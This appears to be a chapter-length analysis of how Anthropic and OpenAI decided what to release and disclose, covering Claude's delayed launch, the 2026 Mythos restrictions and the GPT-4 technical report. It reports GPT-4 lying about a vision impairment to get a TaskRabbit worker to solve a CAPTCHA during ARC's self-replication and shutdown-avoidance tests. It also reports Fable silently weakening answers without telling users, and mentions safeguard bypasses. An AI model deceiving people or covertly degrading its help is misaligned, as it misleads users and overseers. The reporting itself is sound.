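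Anthropic needed money less urgently in mid-2022 than it would a few months later. In April it had announced $580 million of new funding in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, so it could pay its researchers without selling anything. Bankman-Fried and two other early backers, Jaan Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, were also known for their concern about AI risk, so keeping Claude private was unlikely to upset them and may have pleased them. In the previous section's inequality, the lost income L was small and the gain in reputation b was real, so a cautious lab and a purely commercial one would both have waited.

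FTX collapsed in November 2022, the same month ChatGPT was released. Anthropic had already received FTX's investment, but it lost a likely source of further funding. Google invested in the company in early 2023, and Claude went on sale in March. After November, concern about starting a race was no longer a reason to delay a launch, and Anthropic's need for revenue and a new backer was a reason to go ahead, so the timing doesn't show why Anthropic released Claude when it did.

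Amodei's claim about the cost also depends on hindsight. In an account that Willison (2023) quotes, some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached a million users within five days. If OpenAI's own staff guessed so low, Anthropic's leaders could hardly have known in the summer of 2022 that they were giving up the lead in a huge consumer market. The delay may have cost Anthropic a great deal, but the strength of a costly signal depends on the cost the sender expects, which in 2022 was probably modest.

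### Claude and the launch of ChatGPT

If Anthropic kept Claude private to avoid provoking its rivals, the plan may have failed with OpenAI, the most important of them. The fullest report is Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (11 June 2026). According to the text in The Indian Express, OpenAI employees were already building a "super-assistant" in 2022, while the co-founder John Schulman was separately developing a chat interface. At one point officials considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to get a competing product ready as fast as possible. One person recalled learning that "we got to ship this in two weeks". ChatGPT came out on 30 November.

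Reuters attributes the story to four unnamed people familiar with the matter and cites no document for this part. Briefly's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT and doubled in size. The result was pure chaos*, a summary of another account, also says OpenAI rushed out its chatbot because of rumours about Anthropic, but both accounts may rely on the same people. Before either appeared, and soon after *Core views* was published, a commenter in the AI safety community guessed that someone at OpenAI had seen or heard about a Claude demonstration and that this had largely prompted ChatGPT, but gave the idea only about a 30% chance of being right. Reuters's four sources make it more credible than it was then, but nobody has shown what OpenAI heard.

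A leak would not have been surprising, since friends and family had apparently used Claude in Slack and Anthropic was testing it with outside companies by late 2022. The two-week schedule is also believable, because OpenAI had the model and the beginnings of an interface and only had to combine them.

OpenAI also did not need a leak to learn what large models could do, since it had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Amodei said that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models". If the Reuters account is right, Altman learned from the rumour that a competitor might reach the public before him. Keeping test scores and demonstrations secret does not hide that possibility once a company starts preparing a product. For several months, though, Anthropic's secrecy probably kept the public, investors and less advanced companies from seeing how good chatbots had become.

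Whether Anthropic's decision delayed the race depends on what it is compared with. If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022 and the public had reacted as it did to ChatGPT, the race would have started three to six months earlier than it did, which agrees with Amodei's estimate of a few months. If Anthropic had never built a chatbot, OpenAI might have kept to the idea of launching in March 2023, in which case the race would have started three and a half months later. On these assumptions, withholding Claude delayed the race about as much as building it had hastened the race.

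Both estimates are rough. An unknown start-up's chatbot might have attracted little attention, and OpenAI's March plan was only one that officials had considered. OpenAI made the decision to launch, and a company that builds something in private and lets word get out does less to speed up a race than one that releases its product to millions of people. Still, the episode is awkward for Anthropic's founding strategy, which requires it to train frontier models for safety research without pushing others to go faster. *Core views* acknowledges the problem, saying that Anthropic had to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but also that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier.

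The delay may have disadvantaged Anthropic for years. Reuters says the company spent about three years catching up with OpenAI, until an update to its programming tool, Claude Code, shifted the competition in its favor in late 2025. But the months lost in 2022 explain only part of the gap, because Anthropic had long concentrated on business customers and OpenAI made other advances, such as models trained to reason at length.

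### The dispute over staying behind the frontier

Some people believed that Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude was part of a standing policy. Moskovitz said that Amodei had committed to not "meaningfully" advancing the frontier of AI capabilities, and Branwen had the impression that Anthropic would release only second-best models. The company's early releases were consistent with such a policy. Claude 2 was generally weaker than GPT-4, which had come out four months earlier.

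In March 2024, Anthropic released the Claude 3 family and presented the largest model, Opus, as better than the best models then on the market. People who thought Anthropic had promised otherwise felt misled. In the online discussion *Anthropic AI made the right call*, one participant divided the complaint into three parts: Amodei's reported commitment to Moskovitz, the impression that senior staff had given AI safety researchers in private, and whether Opus was a real advance or only marketed as one. The participant mostly believed the reports about private impressions, but noted that nobody had quotations. The participant did not think Anthropic had broken its commitments on deployment.

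Some Anthropic employees have replied that there was never an explicit commitment. One critic who spoke with them reports that they described staying behind the frontier as roughly what the company had been trying to do a couple of years earlier, a strategic priority rather than a policy. The published text supports them. In *Core views*, Anthropic committed only to being "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities, and said that the gap between Claude and the public state of the art was "smaller", which suggests that Claude was still somewhat ahead when deployment began. Other defenders have pointed out that a company raising billions of dollars would be unlikely to promise investors an inferior product.

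The replies answer the charge of a broken promise better than they explain Anthropic's motive. If employees are right, Anthropic held back in 2022 because of the circumstances at the time, and it was free to change course without telling anyone. By 2024 it had stopped waiting for others to release first, at a time when waiting would have lost it customers. Anthropic argues for competing hard on the grounds that a successful lab can pull its rivals towards better safety practice, which it called a "safety race to the top" in a late 2023 review of its policy work. This argument gives a safety-minded company a reason to release strong models, but it also makes the company's release policy difficult to distinguish from an ordinary competitor's.

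### The 2026 safety policy and Claude Mythos

*Core views* also said that Anthropic planned to promise publicly that it would develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. Anthropic adopted such rules in September 2023 as its Responsible Scaling Policy and rewrote them in February 2026. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic now promises to delay dangerous models only while it believes it has "a significant lead" over its rivals.

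This closely resembles what Anthropic did with Claude, though critics called it a reversal. In 2022 the company believed it was ahead and held Claude back, and it released the model when a rival publicly caught up. There is a reasonable argument for the exception. If competitors are about to offer the same dangerous ability, one lab's pause protects few people and removes a careful developer from the frontier, a drawback Anthropic had already described in 2023. But the duty to wait ends just when waiting would start to hurt the company, so outsiders will learn less about Anthropic's motives from its behaviour under the new policy than they would have under the old one.

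Two months later Anthropic held back another model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at cyberattacks. Anthropic published a 244-page system card for the model on 7 April 2026 but did not intend to release it to the public. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic gave selected technology companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could prepare before other developers had similar models.

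Mythos is often taken as a repeat of the 2022 decision, but Anthropic was now guarding against a different danger and kept different things secret. It resembles OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 more than its own handling of Claude:

| | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude, 2022 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer tell the public what the model could do? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Main danger cited | Misuse | A race between developers (in later accounts) | Cyberattacks |
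| Time until wider release | Nine months | Most of a year | Nine weeks, with safeguards |

The restriction makes more sense as protection against misuse than as an attempt to prevent a race, because a company whose main aim was to prevent a race would not have published 244 pages on its most capable model to date. Giving defenders early access also makes sense for software flaws, because defenders can patch them.

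Anthropic soon widened access to Mythos. According to Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter hostile to the company, Anthropic opened the model to 150 organisations in 15 countries on 2 June and released a version with safeguards, Claude Fable, to the public on 9 June. The newsletter describes the talk of danger as a way to sell the product. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* raises the question of why Anthropic released Fable if Mythos was so dangerous, but accepts that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws and that the cautious roll-out was justified. It adds that someone apparently got around Fable's safeguards shortly after the release. The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models.

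By then Anthropic was not the only lab restricting releases. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) cites TIME reporting that leading companies were increasingly limiting access to their most capable models. In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, and reserved the unrestricted version for vetted researchers in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Within hours, OpenAI announced similar limits for its next model (The Signal, 2026). A lab loses fewer customers by being careful when its main rival is equally careful, so shared restraint is weaker evidence of a lab's motives than restraint it practises alone.

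Anthropic also made Fable weaken its answers when it detected requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, and disclosed this in the system card. Fortune (2026) reported that users would not be told when their answers were weakened, and that researchers and developers were angry about it within hours of the launch. The restriction could slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, in line with Anthropic's old practice of not publishing capabilities research, but it also denied help to the people most likely to build a competing model.

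## What the GPT-4 technical report disclosed and withheld

OpenAI published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* on 14 March 2023, the day it launched the model. The report was 98 pages long, including the system card, but contained very little about how OpenAI had built GPT-4.

In one sentence near the beginning of the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications" of large models as its reasons for withholding further details about GPT-4's architecture and size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. The list ends with "or similar", so it also covers comparable details. OpenAI did not explain which reason applied to which item.

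The GPT-4 technical report describes how the model was built in only a few lines. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. OpenAI trained it on public data, such as text from the internet, and on data licensed from other companies, then fine-tuned it with human feedback. An informed reader could have guessed all of this except the licensed data.

### GPT-3 and GPT-4 compared

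Three years earlier, OpenAI's researchers had described GPT-3 in enough detail for a well-funded team to attempt a copy. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave figures for nearly everything that OpenAI withheld in 2023:

| Item | GPT-3 paper, 2020 | GPT-4 report, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Architecture | Transformer with 96 layers, each 12,288 units wide | "Transformer-style" |
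| Hardware | V100 chips on a Microsoft cluster | Withheld |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | Withheld |
| Training compute | About 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, by the 6 × N × D rule | Withheld |
| Data sources | Five, with the size and share of each | Public and licensed data |
| Training settings | Batches of 3.2 million tokens, learning rate of 0.00006 | Withheld |
| Smaller models trained for comparison | Seven, with the size and settings of each | Plotted only by compute relative to GPT-4 |
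| Weights | Withheld | Withheld |
| Risks | A chapter on misuse, bias and energy use | A system card covering 12 kinds of risk |

The GPT-3 paper described the training data in nearly enough detail to reproduce it. About 60% of the text used in training came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which the researchers had filtered from 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes by keeping pages that resembled high-quality text. Another 22% came from an enlarged version of the Reddit-linked pages used for GPT-2, 16% from two collections of books and 3% from Wikipedia. (The shares exceed 100% because of rounding.) The team repeated the sources it considered more reliable, so training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. Brown and colleagues also admitted that a bug had left some test questions in the training data and that retraining the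 model would have cost too much.

OpenAI was already guarded about books in 2020, when it was open about almost everything else. Its GPT-3 paper, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", described the two book collections, "Books1" and "Books2", only as "internet-based books corpora" and did not say where the books came from.

OpenAI gave a few more facts about GPT-4's data in passing, mostly to help readers interpret test results. Most of the pre-training data is in English, and most of it dates from September 2021 or earlier. OpenAI filtered out some erotic text and added part of a collection of school mathematics problems. It also accidentally included parts of BIG-bench, a set of tests, and then left the BIG-bench results out of the report. A rival could not learn from these facts which websites or books to collect, or in what proportions.

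### Test scores and forecasts

OpenAI disclosed much more about GPT-4's results. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile of human candidates, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the 10th. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 got 86.4% right and GPT-3.5 got 70.0%. OpenAI also had the test translated into 26 other languages, and in 24 of them GPT-4 beat the best previous score in English. People who compared the two models' answers to 5,214 real prompts, without knowing which model wrote them, preferred GPT-4's on 70.2%.

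The report disclosed that GPT-4 ranked below the 5th percentile on the competitive programming site Codeforces and did no better than GPT-3.5 on two high-school English exams. These weak scores make the strong ones more believable. OpenAI also searched its training data for exam questions, ran a second version of each exam without the questions the model had already seen, and reported the lower score. This procedure is sensible, but outsiders could not fully check any of the scores because they would need the training data to confirm that OpenAI found all the overlaps.

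A separate part of the report shows that OpenAI could forecast some of these abilities. Shortly after the main training run began, it predicted GPT-4's final loss, the average error in predicting the next token, with the formula

L(C) = aCᵇ + c.

Here C is training compute and c is the error that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI estimated a, b and c from smaller models, some trained with as little as one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss. Because b is negative, the removable part of the error shrinks as compute grows. If b were −0.05, for example, 10,000 times as much compute would reduce that part by 37%.

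OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before training ended. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI also warned that some abilities remain hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, accuracy had fallen as earlier models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

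In the charts, OpenAI carefully separated results from methods. It scaled the horizontal axis so that GPT-4's compute equals 1, which lets a reader judge the forecast without learning how much compute any of the models used. OpenAI argued that forecasting matters for safety because a lab that knows roughly what a model will be able to do can prepare for it. But the result is also useful to competitors. It shows that small experiments can predict much of what an expensive training run will produce, which makes the investment less risky. Publishing it was therefore an odd choice if OpenAI's main purpose was to slow its rivals down.

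### The system card

The GPT-4 system card described what more than 50 outside experts found when they tried to elicit harmful behaviour from the model. It compared an early version, which had little safety training, with the version OpenAI launched. Some testers put questions about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to both GPT-4 and search engines. In some cases the model saved them several hours of research without loss of accuracy. They could not get it to design new biochemical substances, and its answers to multi-step questions were often vague or wrong. Another tester connected GPT-4 to chemistry software and had it find purchasable substitutes for a leukaemia drug, a procedure that might also work for dangerous compounds.

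OpenAI reported that safety training had made GPT-4 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. On a standard set of provocative prompts, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI also published examples of the launch version's remaining failures and one example of how users could get around its safeguards. A company that cared only about sales would have had little reason to publish these failures, although candour can also improve its reputation and give it some protection when customers complain later.

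OpenAI explained parts of its safety training in some detail, although it had listed "training method" among the things it would not discuss. It gave a copy of GPT-4 a written rubric for distinguishing, for instance, refusals in the desired style, evasive refusals, and harmful answers. This copy graded responses during fine-tuning, and the training software rewarded the main model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. To reduce invented facts, OpenAI had GPT-4 list the errors in its own answers and rewrite the answers, up to five times, then used the before-and-after pairs as training examples.

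OpenAI kept GPT-4's pre-training methods secret but published much of its safety fine-tuning. It found that the model's exam performance came mainly from pre-training and that human feedback barely changed its multiple-choice scores, so the methods it withheld were the ones that made the model capable. A lab concerned about safety would make the same choice. A commercial lab might also withhold pre-training methods to protect its most valuable work, but it would have less reason to publish techniques that make a chatbot more accurate and less likely to refuse ordinary questions, since customers pay for both.

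### Which motive explains each omission

**Architecture and size.** These details would help a competitor most and be of little use to a fraudster. The parameter count indicates what a model costs to train and run, so a rival could use it to estimate OpenAI's profit margin. Knowing the architecture would save a rival from testing designs that don't work.

**Hardware.** In 2020, OpenAI's researchers named GPT-3's chips and the supplier of its cluster in a single sentence, with no obvious ill effects. The name of a chip tells a rival little. The number of chips and the length of the training run matter more, because

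C ≈ chips × seconds × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved.

A competitor that knew what hardware a model was trained on, and for how long, could estimate the training compute fairly well. Keeping the hardware secret makes sense mainly as a way to hide how much compute was used.

The GPT-4 technical report withheld the model's training compute, which would show roughly how much computing power a company needs to build a frontier model. There is a safety case for withholding it, because a surprisingly low figure might persuade more companies to compete. Keeping new competitors out is also good for business, so there are both safety and commercial reasons to withhold the figure.

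The risk of misuse gives some reason to withhold the training method. A hostile state with its own data centres could follow a good recipe and build a model without safeguards. But few groups could afford to do so, and most of those that could were OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI emphasized the engineering that made large training runs predictable, which suggests that it considered this work a major achievement, and a company has a commercial reason to keep such work to itself.

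**Dataset construction.** Rivals can easily copy a good choice of data, as the Reddit rule for GPT-2 showed. The best argument that disclosure would enable misuse is that an attacker who knew OpenAI's sources could plant misleading text in them, but any model trained on much of the public internet runs that risk anyway. The dataset is also the only item on the list that could expose OpenAI to lawsuits.

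The misuse argument applies much more strongly to the weights, which OpenAI didn't put on its list. According to the system card, fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour but leaves the abilities of the pre-trained model in place. Anyone with the weights could train the refusals away and recover something like the early version, which helped testers plan attacks. The card's alarming findings are therefore good reasons to offer GPT-4 only through an API, but they don't explain why OpenAI also withheld the model's parameter count.

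That leaves race dynamics as the only safety argument that covers the whole list. OpenAI discussed racing at length in the system card, but in connection with the launch and its publicity, and did not argue that publishing the model's size or training method would speed up a race. Competition, by contrast, explains every item directly, and OpenAI named it as a reason.

### Copyright as an unstated motive

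Within days of GPT-4's launch, Andres Guadamuz, who studies intellectual property law at the University of Sussex, suggested that OpenAI's secrecy might be a legal defence, though OpenAI did not mention legal risk. He said in Fast Company Middle East's *Critics denounce a lack of transparency around GPT-4's tech* that it was perhaps a response to the trouble facing Stability AI. The photo agency Getty had sued that company in January 2023 for allegedly training its image generator on Getty's pictures. "Openness makes you vulnerable," Guadamuz said, and he expected such secrecy to become standard.

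In June 2023 the novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad sued OpenAI, alleging that it had copied their books to train its models. Their lawyers based part of the complaint on the 2020 GPT-3 paper. They quoted its description of two book collections, Books1 and Books2, compared the size of the collections with what was available online, and argued that Books2 could only have come from pirate libraries. They had no similar description for GPT-4, so they could only point out that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its dataset.

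In filings unsealed in 2024 in a case brought by the Authors Guild, OpenAI's lawyers said that the company had stopped training on the book collections Books1 and Books2 in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022 because it no longer used them. The plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that the collections contained more than 100,000 published books. In November 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about deleting data that came from Library Genesis, a pirate library.

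By OpenAI's account, it deleted the collections around when GPT-4 was finishing training, months before it published the GPT-4 report. This timing makes it more likely that the company already saw its book data as a liability, but other explanations are possible, including the one its lawyers gave. The dates also don't show which books, if any, GPT-4 was trained on.

Legal exposure explains two of OpenAI's disclosure choices better than competition does. OpenAI was vague about books in a 2020 paper that gave rivals almost everything else, and it mentioned that it had licensed some of GPT-4's data while saying almost nothing else about that data. But the legal motive can explain only the secrecy about the dataset, since nobody was likely to sue over a parameter count. Secrecy also did not stop authors and newspapers from suing, and once they had sued, courts could order OpenAI to show its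 data to their lawyers.

### Acceleration risk and the launch date

OpenAI used "acceleration risk" to mean the risk that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and shorten the time until more powerful AI arrives. To measure it, the company recruited forecasters with good records in competitions and asked them how changing features of GPT-4's release, such as its timing, publicity and sales method, would affect concrete signs of acceleration.

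The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including delaying the launch by a further six months and promoting GPT-4 more quietly than OpenAI had promoted GPT-3. A separate analysis concluded that GPT-4 would affect other countries mainly by increasing demand for competing products there.

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 anyway. It gave a partial reason for rejecting quieter publicity, saying it had learned from recent releases that a low-key launch does little when the public can easily try a striking new ability. ChatGPT fits that description. OpenAI did not explain why it rejected delaying another six months or publish the forecasters' numbers, so readers cannot tell how much the delay would have helped. If the benefit was tiny, the launch was easy to defend. The race may also have already begun by then, and OpenAI may not have wanted to fall behind.

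The examples OpenAI gave of its questions to the forecasters all concern how it showed and sold GPT-4. The system card contains evidence that showing the model to the world would contribute to a race, and OpenAI acted against those forecasts. OpenAI also withheld the model's architecture and training compute, but it reported no forecast of what would happen if it published them, so the system card contains no evidence that keeping its methods secret would restrain a race.

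OpenAI wrote that acceleration risk was one reason it had spent months on safety research and testing before launching GPT-4. At launch it gave the period as "eight months", a wording preserved in *GPT 4*, a reference page on the model. The March 2024 version of the text gives six months and adds a footnote that some safety work began earlier. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, between six and a half and seven and a half months before the launch, so neither figure matches exactly.

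OpenAI probably did give something up by waiting, because for months it had a much better model than the one it was selling. But it also needed some of that time to fine-tune GPT-4, connect it to its products and prepare its computers for customers, as any developer would have. Some of the public also got access before the launch. Microsoft confirmed on launch day that its new Bing chatbot, open to testers since February, was already running on GPT-4. OpenAI did not say how much of the delay was for safety and how much it needed anyway, so the months before the launch are only modest evidence of restraint.

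### What outside auditors could see

After listing what it would withhold, OpenAI wrote that it was committed to independent auditing. It said it planned to give further technical details to "additional third parties" who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency.

The wording committed OpenAI to little. OpenAI set no date, named no recipients, and did not promise to publish their advice or announce that it had consulted them. It would choose the third parties itself, and they would advise on disclosure, a narrower task than auditing the model. Outsiders could not tell from the report whether OpenAI kept the promise.

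The GPT-4 Technical Report is more informative about testing by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. OpenAI gave ARC early access to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. ARC connected the model to a program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then examined whether such a system, starting with a cloud server and a little money, could make more money and spread to other computers.

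ARC's tasks included phishing a particular person, installing a language model on a new server and hiring human help. In one trial, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Overall, ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own.

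ARC worked under two limits that weaken this result. It could not fine-tune the model, and fine-tuning on a task can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. It also never had access to the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at some of the problem-solving that had limited earlier versions. The system card acknowledges both limits and says that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning, which had not happened when OpenAI released the model.

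The limits may have been due to a tight schedule rather than commercial secrecy or a wish to hide something from ARC. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before the release, so it may not have had a final model to give ARC until shortly before launch. But OpenAI could have put the audit first and delayed the launch, and its own forecasters had told it that a delay would reduce acceleration.

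ARC called the testing "insufficient for many reasons", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up*. The same article quotes Aviv Ovadya, another outside tester, who concluded that "red teaming alone is not enough". He wanted companies to also use a new model to build defences for the institutions it might harm. OpenAI had acknowledged in the system card that its expert testing was not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks.

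The Federation of American Scientists also compared OpenAI's process with the voluntary risk framework that the US standards agency NIST had published in January 2023. OpenAI had taken some steps in each of the framework's categories of mapping, measuring and managing risks. But the framework does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so OpenAI could follow it and still decide for itself when GPT-4 was safe enough. The article still cited the system card as an example of how open other labs should be about their safety practices.

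On the evidence OpenAI published, GPT-4's outside testers were told less about how the model was built than GPT-2's partners were in 2019. Those partners studied a model whose size and design OpenAI had already published. The GPT-4 system card describes giving ARC and other testers access to early versions of the model that the public never got, but does not mention giving them its training details.

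### How researchers reacted in March 2023

Many researchers were more critical of the missing details than impressed by the test scores. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the data company Nomic AI, wrote on launch day that "we can call it shut on 'Open' AI", because OpenAI was disclosing nothing about the contents of GPT-4's training set. He was nearly right, as OpenAI disclosed only a few details about dates, language and licensed data. Silicon Republic (2023) reported his complaint alongside the response of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, who told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research openly. His response defended closed development in general but did not explain why the sources of the training data had to be secret.

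Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, wanted the data because researchers who know what a dataset contains can point out what is missing from it. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Fast Company Middle East, which published her comments. In the system card, however, OpenAI admitted that it had designed and tested most of its safeguards in English and from an American point of view, and that its expert testers mostly had ties to Western countries. These admissions are useful, but they cover only the gaps OpenAI had noticed, not the others that Raicu argued outsiders could find.

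Nick Seaver, who directs a programme on science, technology and society at Tufts University, was struck by how prominently OpenAI had presented GPT-4's scores on the bar exam and the law school admission test. He thought such exams were already a bad way of evaluating people. OpenAI had no direct reply to this either. In the report, it called GPT-4 less capable than humans in many real situations and warned that the model still invented facts. The scores made better publicity than these warnings, but a careful reader would not have taken the scores as proof that GPT-4 could replace a lawyer.

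Catherine Flick, who studies computing and social responsibility at De Montfort University, was the harshest critic. She called the appeal to safety a "cop-out" and said the real reason was "entirely the competitive landscape". She also accused companies of rushing out untested prototypes to stay ahead and promising to fix problems such as transparency later. OpenAI did not respond to this in the article, although it had already described its months of testing in the system card. "Untested" is unfair, since more than 50 outside experts had examined the model. "Entirely" also goes too far, because OpenAI published safety methods that a purely competitive company might have kept secret. But Flick's argument was stronger than OpenAI's on the architecture, hardware and training compute, because OpenAI had cited safety without explaining how publishing those details would make anyone less safe.

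## What OpenAI's leaders said in public and in private

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for secrecy without saying which mattered more. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, put competition first in interviews published the next day. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research openly. Yet in January 2016, three weeks after the company's launch, he had told the other founders in an email that it should become less open over time. OpenAI published that email only in 2024, after Elon Musk sued the company.

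### Altman's footnote of February 2023

On 24 February 2023, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay by Sam Altman, 18 days before launching GPT-4. Altman argued for releasing increasingly powerful systems one after another, so that society could adapt while the stakes were low. He thought it important to share information about progress with the public and to submit new systems to independent audits before release. He also wanted major governments to have insight into training runs above a certain size.

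Altman mentioned openness only in a footnote, as an example of how badly experts had predicted the course of AI. "We were wrong in our original thinking about openness," he wrote, a line that TechTalks' *OpenAI’s AGI strategy* (2023) quoted three days later. He explained that OpenAI had once thought it should release everything, but now thought it should work out how to safely share access to its systems and their benefits. OpenAI still released some work as open source and expected to release more.

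Under this definition, a company can be open if it lets people use a model, even if it doesn't tell them how to build one. TechTalks took the footnote to mean that OpenAI would keep its more capable models behind APIs, and OpenAI did so with GPT-4 the following month.

Altman did not mention competitors in the footnote, and the word "safely" is his only hint of why OpenAI became less open. He also wrote that OpenAI had not expected scale to matter as much as it did, and that once it understood this, it realised it could not raise enough money as a non-profit. He presented the lessons about openness and funding separately, but they are probably connected, because investors who pay billions for a model expect the company to stop competitors from copying it.

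The essay is in tension with OpenAI's refusal to disclose GPT-4's training compute, though the two are compatible if OpenAI meant to inform governments privately. But GPT-4 had finished training six months before Altman published the essay, so he already knew roughly what it could do, and he probably knew how little OpenAI would disclose about it.

### Sutskever's interviews about GPT-4

Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI's two reasons for secrecy, competition and safety, were self-evident (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to build, and that many other companies wanted to do the same thing. He described the secrecy as a sign that the field was maturing. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", he said, but he expected that to change as it became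 easier to do great harm with AI models.

Fortune published a similar answer from Sutskever the same day. He said OpenAI was secretive primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*). OpenAI did not want commercial rivals to replicate its achievement quickly. Sutskever added that limiting information about how developers had created their models would be important for safety in future.

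Sutskever gave the same ranking the following month at a Stanford University seminar, available as Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023). The host asked whether OpenAI had become closed because of concern about powerful AI or because it needed money from Microsoft and others. Sutskever replied that models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the reason. "Right now, it is indeed the competitive phase," he said.

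These answers are the best direct evidence of why OpenAI kept GPT-4's details secret. Critics were already accusing the company of using safety as an excuse, so safety would have been the more flattering answer, but Sutskever cited competition all three times. He also took the dangers seriously, and a few months later he became co-leader of an OpenAI team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Still, OpenAI's other leaders may have weighed the reasons differently. Sutskever also told the Stanford audience that OpenAI's founders, apart from Altman, held equity in the company, and shareholders generally like to hear that a company protects its technology.

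Vincent also asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, and Sutskever gave his best-known reply. "We were wrong," he said. "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that anyone who believes AGI will be extremely powerful should see that open-sourcing it makes no sense, and he expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years.

His argument was about systems much more powerful than GPT-4, which he said was not yet at the dangerous level, so it was not his explanation for the secrecy about GPT-4. At Stanford he gave the example of an AI that someone could tell to set up a biological research laboratory, and that would then do the paperwork, hire the technicians and run the experiments by itself. He thought open-sourcing a model that capable would obviously be irresponsible. He called open source "a great thing" for less capable models, and acknowledged that it could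 prevent a few companies from controlling the technology.

The argument is also about open-sourcing, which is different from publishing technical details. Open-sourcing a model normally means releasing its code and weights, but OpenAI could have published GPT-4's parameter count and training compute without releasing the model.

The two can be connected, because methods accumulate from one model to the next, and a lab that waits until a model is dangerous before hiding its methods will already have published most of them. This is close to Bostrom's long-run argument for withholding methods, and it would justify secrecy about GPT-4 even if GPT-4 was fairly harmless. Sutskever came close to this argument when he told Fortune that safety would eventually require labs to say less about how they built their models. But he was talking about later systems, and he did not offer it as OpenAI's reason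 in March 2023.

Vincent also asked whether OpenAI was hiding its training data to avoid lawsuits. Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters, so he attributed this secrecy to competition as well. He did not answer when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data contained no pirated material, so avoiding lawsuits may also have been a motive.

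Sutskever conceded that if more people studied the models, everyone would learn more about them, and said OpenAI gave certain academic and research institutions access for that reason. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details. But she worried about the concentration of power and did not think individual companies should make such decisions. She wanted agreed rules and independent third parties to help judge whether a model was safe to release. The access Sutskever described does not address that concern, because OpenAI chose which institutions received it.

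When Kahn asked how OpenAI had made GPT-4 invent fewer facts, Sutskever said, "We just teach it not to hallucinate." Two colleagues were more specific. Jakub Pachocki, a researcher on the project, attributed part of the improvement to a larger model and more training data, which confirmed that GPT-4 was bigger than its predecessor but not by how much. Ryan Lowe, who helped lead the company's alignment work, said OpenAI had refined the model partly with feedback from ChatGPT users. OpenAI lost little by explaining that technique, because a competitor couldn't use it without millions of users of its own.

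### The email of January 2016

Sutskever had discussed the same question in private seven years earlier. On 2 January 2016 he wrote to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, about *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay the blogger Scott Alexander had published six days after OpenAI's launch. A correspondent had asked Musk for his counter-arguments to it.

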